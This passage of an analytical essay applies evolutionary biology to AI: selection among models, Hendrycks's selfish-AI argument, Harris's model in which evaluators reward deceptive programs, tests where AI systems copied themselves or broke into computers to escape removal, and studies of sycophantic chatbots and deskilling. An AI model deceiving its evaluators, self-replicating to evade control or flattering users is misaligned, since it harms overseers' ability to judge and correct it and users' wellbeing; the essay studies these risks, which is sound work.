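Here *K* is the number of symbionts in each host, *N* is the number of hosts and *m* is the chance that a host receives a symbiont from another host each generation. With 100 symbionts per host and strict inheritance, the effective number is 100. In a population of a million hosts, it rises to 300 if one host in 10,000 receives a symbiont from another host each generation, which gives selfish variants a better chance of spreading. Lynch and colleagues conclude that a symbiont will evolve to serve its host only under narrow conditions, including strict inheritance and a large enough host population.

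In the model, a host treats all its symbionts alike, whereas real hosts can often expel a poor one or feed a better one more, as *Paramecium* and legumes appear to do. The model may therefore underestimate how often hosts gain the advantage. Mitochondria nearly meet the conditions in which the model favours the host, since cells mostly inherit them from one parent and rarely exchange them.

How much the host gained from mitochondria is uncertain. Many biologists think mitochondria provided the extra energy that made large, complex cells possible. *Endosymbiosis* disputes this because complex cells do not grow faster than bacteria of similar size. Mitochondria may have become indispensable without giving the first hosts much advantage over their competitors.

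Whether absorption was good for the ancestors of mitochondria also depends on what counts as a gain. Their lineage has survived for more than 1.5 billion years and exists in almost every complex organism. But free-living alphaproteobacteria have survived too, so absorption was not the only way to survive. Failed mergers may have left no trace (Space Daily, *Every living eukaryote appears to descend from a single ancestral lineage*, 2026), so survivorship bias makes the mitochondrion a poor guide to a captured bacterium's prospects.

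Mitochondria have been extremely successful by number of copies, since a single human body contains trillions of them. But each copy carries only a remnant of the ancestor's genome, and a symbiont can multiply while it deteriorates, as *Hodgkinia* has. Mitochondria have also lost almost all their autonomy. They cannot live alone, build most of their own parts, or divide without proteins from their hosts.

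None of these measures captures welfare, or how well a life goes for the one living it. There is no good evidence that bacteria have experiences, so the ancestors of mitochondria may have had no welfare to lose. A partner that has welfare could survive and multiply inside a larger whole and still be much worse off than before.

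## Do AI systems evolve, and who does the selecting?

Natural selection shaped the fig, the wasp and the mitochondrion without any plan. People build AI systems on purpose, so it is not obvious that the same process applies to them. If it does, a partnership depends most on who or what determines which systems get copied.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population vary, offspring inherit some of their parents' traits, and some variants reproduce more than others. These conditions do not require genes or living things, so we can check whether AI models meet them.

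Training usually meets the three conditions for natural selection poorly. A standard training run takes one model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. This resembles learning more than natural selection, because no population of rivals is reproducing. Some developers, however, do breed AI systems. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding program from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result on programming tasks. Programs that do well produce more offspring. This process meets all three conditions, although people chose the tests.

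Copying a finished model provides inheritance without variation. A company can run the same model on thousands of machines, but selection cannot act among identical copies. Variation comes from developers who build different models and from users who adapt models whose parameters are publicly available.

New models inherit much from old ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that even a model trained from scratch reuses successful designs, data and training methods. Models can also inherit from rivals. In Hendrycks's example from web browsers, Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. A model's parents are hard to identify when traits move this freely between lineages.

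Release, user adoption and retirement together produce differential reproduction, in which some models leave more descendants than others. A popular model attracts imitators and earns money that its developer can use to build similar successors. Developers eventually withdraw models that few people use. But whether popularity leads to descendants depends on human decisions. A company can abandon a popular design. It can also restore a retired model from stored files, which isn't possible for an extinct species.

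Successive generations of AI models therefore evolve in Lewontin's sense. So does a herd of dairy cows, so we can infer little from his conditions about which traits will spread. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, traits pass from parent to offspring in small, undirected steps. AI development is a marginal case because the changes are often large and deliberate, and developers borrow heavily across lineages.

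In *Biology don't care* (2026), published on Pharyngula, the biologist PZ Myers complains that AI advocates use crude, mangled versions of evolutionary concepts. One old mistake is to treat evolution as progress, with machines as the next stage. Another is to assume that anything under selection must want to survive. Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, according to how well they perform a task. Animals that die before reproducing leave no offspring, so evolution has favored self-preservation in animals from the start, whereas a language model can have many successors without ever having protected itself.

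### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if its behaviour helps it propagate at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Genes for sparing the cubs would become less common, even though the lions don't intend that result. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to have a similar effect on AI. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second may earn more and spread further. He expects companies that hand more decisions to their agents to outcompete cautious ones,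 until people have little say in what the next generation is like. That generation could also arrive quickly, since software can change far faster than a species can.

The argument is strongest as a warning about what markets reward. A company can unintentionally end up with a deceptive agent by repeatedly choosing the agent with the best results without finding out how it got them.

Hendrycks's argument is weaker as a prediction that selection will produce selfishness in general. He defines selfishness very broadly, saying that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly. That definition would also cover a tractor that replaces farm workers. His biological examples also come mostly from the wild, where no one removes the animals that behave badly.

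### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems resemble domesticated animals more than wild ones. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. This breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as natural selection in lions does, but it has produced nearly the opposite temperament. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, and they can select against signs of selfishness.

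Competition between developers need not make AI less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. Boudry and Friederich note that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its developers understand less about how it works.

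They also stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some breeders want aggressive dogs and an army may want lethal AI. Domestication only means that someone else controls reproduction, so the outcome depends on what the breeder wants and how well the breeder can judge the results.

*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. The three researchers doubt that breeders of AI can stay in control. They argue that farmers could safely breed cows for milk because a cow that gives more milk is no harder to control, but that developers select AI for greater cognitive ability, which is the advantage that lets people control other species.

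Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player and no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money has many more ways to get around the people overseeing it. The chess example shows that ability does not automatically bring a desire to escape, but it does not show that control stays easy as ability grows.

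Another dispute is over whether it matters that AI systems have many breeders. Müller and colleagues point out that a developer may select for docility, a platform for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry says that this is still breeding, much as thousands of farmers and dog owners produced many different crops and breeds. He is right that these people's aims explain the result better than blind selection does, but the result can harm people either way.

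### How breeders can select for deception

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a mixture of human and machine control. AI programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. If *y* is the amount of each program in the population, then

*y* of program *n* in the next generation = sum over all programs *m* of *Q*(*n*, *m*) × *f*(*m*) × *y*(*m*)

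Here *f*(*m*) is the fitness people assign to program *m*, and *Q*(*n*, *m*) is the chance that *m* designs *n* as its successor. People control *f*, so they can refuse to run a program's designs, but they do not control *Q*, so they do not choose what it designs.

Success in this model depends on a program's whole line of descendants. As an invented example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, A's line grows to 3 units and stays there, while B's grows to 2, then 4, then 8. An evaluator who looked only at the first generation would choose A, even though B's line overtakes it in the second.

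Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real usefulness and one from deceiving the evaluator. An honest program might score 10 for usefulness and 0 for deception, while a rival scores 9 and 3. The rival's total is 12, so it gets more descendants even though it is less useful. Harris proves that, under certain conditions, the population approaches the maximum of both parts. These conditions are that fitness has an upper limit, that programs can approach both maxima at once, and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself.

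This result weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They say the argument from deception risks circularity, because an AI would hide selfish motives from its breeders only if it were already selfish. In Harris's model, deception spreads because evaluators reward it, whatever the programs' motives. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to notice deception and select against it. Boudry observes that AI companies do retrain models that appear to deceive, and that deception therefore reduces fitness.

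Retraining acts like a sanction, so its effect depends partly on how reliably the company detects deception. Catching most lies selects for honesty, but if the company catches only clumsy ones, the lies that remain will be harder to detect. Harris suggests judging programs by objective tasks instead of human impressions, which would remove the reward for fooling people. Programs could still find ways to score well without doing what the designers intended.

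Even honest evaluation can miss rare failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which limits testing. If a model fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 independent tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but breeders' mistakes mostly stayed local, whereas a company can distribute a flawed model to millions of people in a day.

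Boudry and Friederich's argument is therefore persuasive for systems whose developers control copying and can judge the traits they care about. Hendrycks's warning becomes more relevant as evaluators become less able to see how a system gets its results, or as successful systems gain influence over the choice of their successors.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection would act on AI systems that escape human control and copy themselves. Similarly, when domesticated animals "go feral" and regain control of their own reproduction, blind selection takes over from the breeder. Such selection can produce parasites. In Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them, and so did parasites of those parasites.

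Müller and colleagues cite recent tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. Evolution could begin only if the copies also varied and passed on their differences. Attempts to remove the copies might then favour those best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, but doubts that it would be an existential threat, because defenders would keep adapting, as they do against computer viruses, and because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The parasite comparison suffers from survivorship bias, since parasites that exterminated their hosts usually died with them. A parasite also needs a living host, whereas a self-copying AI needs computers and electricity. People supply both now, but nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that they always will.

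Both sides want to prevent this. Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become capable of evolving.

### Horses and tractors

In 2015 the archaeologist Melinda Zeder defined domestication as a lasting mutualism in which one species gains significant influence over another's reproduction and care to secure a more predictable supply of something it wants. Domesticated members of the other species gain an advantage over those outside the relationship. Cattle give people milk and meat, and people have made cattle far more numerous than their wild ancestors ever were, though not necessarily better off.

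Specialists still disagree about how to define domestication. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept a critic's point that their definition does not distinguish domesticated species from those, such as house mice, that have merely adapted to living around people. The distinction matters here because control over reproduction makes the partnership so unequal.

American horses illustrate the inequality. Around 1918, US farms had roughly 26 million horses and mules. Then farmers bought tractors, and cars and lorries took over transport. By 1960 only about 3 million remained. Farmers bred fewer replacements and sent many older animals to slaughter. Mules are almost always sterile, so their numbers depended on people breeding horses with donkeys.

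People abandoned their partnership with horses because they had found a substitute for the horses' work, and the animals still needed feeding. At their peak, horses and mules consumed the produce of about a quarter of American cropland. The horses had not cheated or become worse at pulling ploughs. A root fungus that loses one plant may still have others to live on, but horses had no comparable alternative and nothing they could withhold.

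Horse numbers later recovered partly because people liked horses and enjoyed riding them, but the population stayed far below what farm work had supported. The corresponding protection for people would be alignment, meaning how much an AI values human welfare for its own sake. The example of horses suggests that this concern has to be strong and directed at people's wellbeing. Someone who is fond of horses may want only one, and may care more about racing than about the horse's wellbeing.

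### Which side is the domesticator?

People are currently the domesticators, if the domesticator is whichever party controls the other's reproduction. They decide which models to train, copy and retire, and no AI system controls whether people have children. Developers replace a model when something better becomes available, much as farmers around 1920 were replacing plough horses with tractors.

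The thing being selected can still influence the people selecting it. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar. Boudry finds this kind of talk misleading because human tastes are enough to explain the breeding. Nothing in a spaniel is planning the breeding programme, even if one could say that its genes manipulate people into finding floppy ears attractive. An AI that can predict how people will respond to it, and choose its behaviour accordingly, could influence its own selection in a way that no beet or spaniel can.

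The roles could also reverse without AI ever controlling human births, because Zeder's definition includes care as well as reproduction. People could first lose control over the care they receive. If AI systems ran farms, power grids and hospitals and made the important decisions about them, people's living conditions would depend on those decisions.

Yet people have advantages that horses lacked when tractors replaced them. People invented the technology that might replace them, own the computers it runs on, make the laws and can see the change coming. Their position would come to resemble the horses' only if those advantages stopped working, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about dependence than as a forecast.

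### The Red King effect

AI systems change much faster than people do. In an evolutionary arms race, faster evolution usually helps, which biologists call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. But in *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that the slower-evolving species in a mutualism can win a larger share of the benefits. The slower species cannot adjust quickly, so its partner has to adapt to it, much as a bargainer has to adapt to someone who cannot change an offer.

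A simple game shows how this works. Each side has a population whose members are either generous or selfish, and each pair receives these payoffs:

| | Slow side generous | Slow side selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast side generous** | 3 each | Slow side 4, fast side 2 |
| **Fast side selfish** | Slow side 2, fast side 4 | 0 each |

A selfish individual does best against a generous partner, but giving way to a selfish partner is better than a clash. The populations therefore tend to end up with one side selfish and the other generous. Which side gets the higher payoff depends on the initial mix of selfish and generous individuals in each population.

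Let *s* be the share of the slow side that is selfish at the start. On average, a member of the fast side gets

- 3 × (1 − *s*) + 2 × *s* = 3 − *s* from being generous
- 4 × (1 − *s*) + 0 × *s* = 4 − 4*s* from being selfish

Generosity gives the fast side a higher payoff when *s*, the selfish share of the slow side, is greater than one third. If the fast side adapts at once, it becomes generous above that threshold, and the slow side then gradually becomes entirely selfish and gets a payoff of 4. If every starting value of *s* is equally likely, the slow side wins two thirds of the time.

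If the payoffs are 5 and 1 instead of 4 and 2, generosity gives the fast side 3 − 2*s* and selfishness gives it 5 − 5*s*, so generosity gives the higher payoff only when *s* is greater than two thirds. The slow side now wins from only one third of the starting points, so speed is now an advantage.

The two games differ in two quantities. Let *a* be what a player gains by exploiting a generous partner instead of being generous too, and *b* what it gains by giving way to a selfish partner instead of clashing. The slow side wins from a fraction *b* / (*a* + *b*) of the starting points. In the first game *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, and in the second *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. Being slow helps when *b* is larger than *a*, because the fast side then gives way sooner.

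Later models qualify the effect further. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could shift the advantage from one side to the other. Bergstrom and Lachmann's companion paper, *The Red King Effect*, found that population structure could increase the slower species' advantage.

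*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes several things that "faster evolution" can mean: shorter generations, more mutations, stronger selection or a larger population. It also distinguishes the short run, in which the starting point largely decides the outcome, from the long run, in which rare mutations occasionally move the populations from one arrangement to the other. One of the games it studies is the first game above with its payoffs halved. In games of this kind, shorter generations are a disadvantage in the short run and make no difference in the long run. Stronger selection and a larger population are also disadvantages in the short run, but become advantages in the long run.

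This makes it risky to infer anything from the speed of AI development alone. Frequent releases resemble short generations, whereas a market that quickly eliminates weaker products is more like strong selection, and the two can have different effects. If the relationship became a pure contest, in which one side's gain was the other's loss, the faster side would have the long-run advantage in the model of Veller and colleagues, whatever made it faster.

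### Foresight, design and agreements

The populations in these models respond only to current payoffs. People can look further ahead, and advanced AI might too. Suppose half of the slow side is selfish in the first game. A member of the fast side gets 2.5 by being generous and 2 by being selfish, so a population that responds only to current payoffs becomes generous and ends up with 2. A population with foresight could stay selfish, accept the lower payoff until the slow side became generous, and end up with 4. Foresight can thus remove the advantage of being slow, provided that the fast side can wait long enough. If both sides have foresight and stay selfish, each gets 0.

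Through deliberate design, a developer can try to train an AI to stay generous even when selfishness would benefit it. Engineers can also learn why a model failed, whereas natural selection merely removes it. Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent planning to replace blind selection even if AI systems take over their own development, since a highly capable AI would have little reason to leave its future to chance. Such planning makes selfishness less likely to evolve by accident, but it does not make the outcome better for people, because an AI may design its successors for purposes people do not share.

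Agreements can preserve outcomes that evolution and short-sighted self-interest would not. Mutual generosity gives each side 3 in both games, but it is unstable because either side could get 4 in the first or 5 in the second by turning selfish. An expected penalty of more than 1 in the first game, or more than 2 in the second, would remove the temptation. Figs and wasps cannot negotiate such a penalty in advance or appoint someone to impose it. People and AI systems might be able to, if each could verify what the other had done and the enforcer stayed strong enough to penalise either.

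## Do today's AI systems help or exploit the people who use them?

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is dealing with both a model and the company that runs it. For now, the company fits the role of partner better than the model does. It collects the money and decides how to train the model and whether the model will have successors. Its income and number of users can stand in for fitness, since they help fund the next generation of models. This could change if AI systems came to control resources of their own.

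It is harder to find a stand-in on the human side. Mohseni's payoff measures how far people get what their behavior suggests they want, which works badly for a product that people find hard to put down. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning behaves as if they want to, but may regret it the next day. It is safer to judge a product by how it affects what its users would value on reflection, such as their health, skills and friendships.

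By these measures, a product is a parasite if its company gains while its users end up worse off than if the product had never existed. It cheats if it does better than rival products by leaving its users worse off than the rivals' users. A product can cheat and still be worth having. If every product on the market had the same fault, none would be cheating, however much harm they did.

### The smartphone as a parasite

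In 2025 the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argued in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* that smartphones can be parasites on their users. In an essay republished by ScienceAlert, they define a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship with a host while harming it. ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from Brown's university, describes how phones might fit this definition. Phones first helped people stay in touch and find information, but some apps now serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. These apps keep people scrolling and provoke outrage, often against users' expressed wishes. Brown therefore compares users and phones to hosts and parasites "at least some of the time".

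Hosts can restore a mutualism if they can detect exploitation and respond to it. Brown thinks phone users will struggle to do either, because the exploitation is often hidden and they rely on their phones for tasks such as navigation and remembering things. In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks argue that individual choice cannot reliably solve the problem because technology companies know so much more than their users. Brown and Brooks favour collective measures, such as restrictions on addictive features and Australia's ban on social media for under-age users.

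The argument gives good reason to think that users and companies have conflicting interests, but parasitism is harder to establish. A soybean gives up resources to feed its bacteria but still gains overall, and a phone that wastes an hour of someone's evening may also have helped them get home safely. Deciding whether the relationship is parasitic requires weighing the benefits against the harms, and the result could differ between two apps on the same phone. Being unable to give up a phone is evidence of dependence, but a person can depend on a phone whether it helps or harms them overall.

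The same conflict of interest can arise with chatbots. A company that sells advertising gains from longer conversations, and one that sells subscriptions still needs its customers to come back. Developers also train models to give answers that people like. If people like being told they are right, this training can unintentionally produce a model that flatters them.

### Flattery and heavy use

AI models often flatter their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The team also gave them 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

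The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, and for the other half it disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Many described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", which supports Brown's point that exploitation is hard to detect.

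This looks like cheating, because the product gains from the behaviour that harms the user. But the flattering chatbot was typical of the market, so it had no advantage over the average competitor. The experiments also compared flattery with disapproval, not with receiving no advice. Cheng and colleagues suspect that flattery may leave people worse off than asking nobody would, but this is untested. The effect is not peculiar to machines either. In another of the experiments, flattering replies had much the same effect when the researchers said a person had written them.

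There is less evidence about heavy use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for initial differences. However, participants chose how long to chat, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more as a result. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether even the heaviest users would have been better off without one.

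### When the help is withdrawn

Experiments on skill come closer to testing for parasitism, because many of them include a comparison group without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. Pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints but not answers, or without AI. KQED reports that, compared with pupils without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test that everyone took without AI. Those with the hints-only version solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test.

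On that test, the ordinary chatbot left pupils worse off than no chatbot. They were unlikely to notice, because pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Adults can show a similar effect within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 11 fraction problems and let some participants use GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to the AI solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for the others. An earlier version of the experiment found a much wider gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but the researchers had screened out more weak participants from the group without AI.

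How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on a pretest. The final problems came right after the AI was removed, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

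Other trials have had similar results. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial in which 52 software developers did a coding task, half of them with AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for the others, but developers who had used AI for explanations did not show the same deficit. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it was cheaper. Their later performance without help was more closely related to how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help.

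Some studies find harm, but *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some of the gains from AI remained after the researchers took it away. However, the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so they could not show whether people had learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

Most of these people had failed to learn something new. There is less evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have. In the best-known study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to The ASCO Post, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and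 in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients they examined without it in the months afterwards.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the team did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, and other results, such as the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, did not fall significantly. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, which could reduce detection even if their skill is intact.

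### Lost skills and lost genes

Someone who stops practising a skill because AI does the work resembles a symbiont that loses a gene because its host supplies what the gene produced. In both cases, an ability decays because it is no longer needed, and the loss may not matter until the partner is gone.

The main difference is that people can relearn lost skills, while an isolated symbiont has almost no chance of recovering a lost gene. In its discussion of medical training, *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes bringing back practice as a straightforward cure, in principle, for a faded skill. Children also don't inherit their parents' forgetting, so each new class of medical students can still learn skills their teachers have let fade.

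A profession can recover a lost skill from members who still have it, much as bacteria that swap DNA can recover a gene. Lenharo describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade and, when they lost access to it, could no longer do several routine tasks. They could presumably have relearned those tasks from accountants elsewhere. If a whole generation never learned them, few people would be left to teach them, although accountants would still have textbooks, a backup that bacteria lack.

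### Time saved and cancers found

Many users report large benefits. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that the bottleneck has moved from generating hypotheses to testing them.

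These are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that scientists spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. Even so, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for the true saving to be zero.

Scientists are not typical workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that a third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9 per cent who reported saving at least eight hours accounted for more than half of the total. Workers don't always gain the time they save, since an employer can fill it with more work.

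The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12 per cent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but this difference could be due to chance. Interim results showed that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Patients benefit most, although they don't use the software themselves.

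### Adding up the gains and losses

The mammography trial measured how well radiologists did with AI, while the main finding of the colonoscopy study was about how well doctors did without it once they were used to having it. A fair verdict on either product needs both figures. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the second figure as the "skilling effect", *λ*. It is how well people perform alone after using an algorithm, minus how well they would have performed alone if they had never used it. Let *g* be the gain while they have the AI, measured against the same baseline, and *s* the share of the work they do with it. Then

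overall effect = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *λ*

Suppose AI caused the entire fall in the colonoscopy study, so that *λ* is −6 percentage points. If doctors used AI in half of their colonoscopies, it would have to raise detection by more than 6 points in those cases for patients to benefit overall. If they used it in 95 per cent, a gain of about 0.3 points would be enough. A negative *λ* is therefore a sign of dependence, but the product is parasitic on this measure only if the overall effect is negative and the company still profits.

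The effect of an AI product depends heavily on how people use it. A pupil has to sit the exam without AI, so *s* is zero there and a negative *λ* is the whole effect. A radiologist who almost always has AI can lose some unaided skill while patients still benefit. Design matters too. Among the Turkish pupils, a chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm caused by one that gave answers. Today's AI systems are therefore mutualists in some uses and probably parasites in a few.

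If a product were becoming parasitic, its overall effect on users would keep falling, and eventually become negative, as people used it for longer or as its maker changed it. A falling *λ* would be an early warning, because it would show that losing access was becoming more harmful. Companies could also test for the conflict that Brown and Brooks describe by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model. If the version that brought people back most often also left them with worse marks or more broken friendships a few months later, the company would be profiting from harm to its users. Surveys could record how many people use a chatbot more than they intend to, and tests could compare what users think they have learned with what they can do.

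These comparisons will become harder to make. Measuring the skilling effect requires a comparison group of people who have never used the AI, and such people are becoming hard to find in many schools and professions.

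## Could humans and AI merge into one evolutionary individual?

Some biologists think that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that selection acts on it as a whole. Dependence alone, such as that of someone who can no longer do a job without AI, does not turn two partners into one organism. Figs and their wasps, for example, cannot do without each other but still reproduce separately.

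A honeybee colony is one example of an evolutionary individual. Colonies differ from one another and produce new colonies, which resemble the old ones because they descend from the same queen. The bees in a colony also meet these conditions, and so do the cells in each bee, so one individual can contain many others. Human societies don't meet them, as Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. One society may expand and displace another, but that is more like grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain than like a hive producing a new hive.

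Researchers disagree about whether a human society can be an evolutionary individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that early human tribes, each with its own culture, became a higher kind of organism at least half a million years ago. It treats such proposals as speculative, partly because people would find it hard to recognise a larger individual that they were part of. Some definitions of an individual require more than reproduction. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, an individual's parts must also depend on each other, work towards shared reproductive goals and have little conflict.

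### Relatives and strangers

New kinds of individual have formed in two main ways, which the biologist David Queller distinguished in 1997. In a fraternal transition, relatives join, as single cells did when they formed the first animals. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as the ancestors of complex cells did.

In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, Queller contrasts what holds groups of relatives together with what holds groups of unrelated partners together. Relatives are much alike, so they gain at first from numbers alone, and kinship limits conflict between them. Most can even give up reproducing. A skin cell, for example, leaves no descendants of its own, but the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Unrelated partners gain from having different abilities. They both go on reproducing, and only their need for each other limits conflict.

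A merger of humans and AI would be an egalitarian transition because it would join two different lineages, though the partners in such a transition need not have equal power. Mitochondria, for example, still reproduce but depend on the nucleus for most of their proteins. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, egalitarian transitions require a change that causes two separately inherited lineages to be passed on together. For people and AI, the obvious candidate is for children to inherit an AI along with their parents' genes.

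### Children who inherit their parents' AI

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, Germany, built his 2023 argument on this possibility. He imagined a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. The device learns from its owner, so each one comes to differ from the others. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The copying rule would give the devices the same properties, and selection could then act on each person and device as a pair.

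Parents could pass AI on to their children without anyone building it into human genes. Rainey notes that they already do something similar when they pass on a phone with their apps and subscriptions. He also considers whether the argument applies equally to hammers, which affect how people live and change in design over time. He answers that AI can learn from its owner and provoke an immediate response, so AI and its owner could adapt to each other much faster.

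The law in this example is what Rainey calls a scaffold, an outside condition that makes a group reproduce as a unit before the group can do so by itself. He describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. The researchers put equal amounts of both in 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and took two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining well to start 60 new ones.

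When the researchers chose the surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells instead, both strains survived, because selection between wells overcame the green strain's advantage within them.

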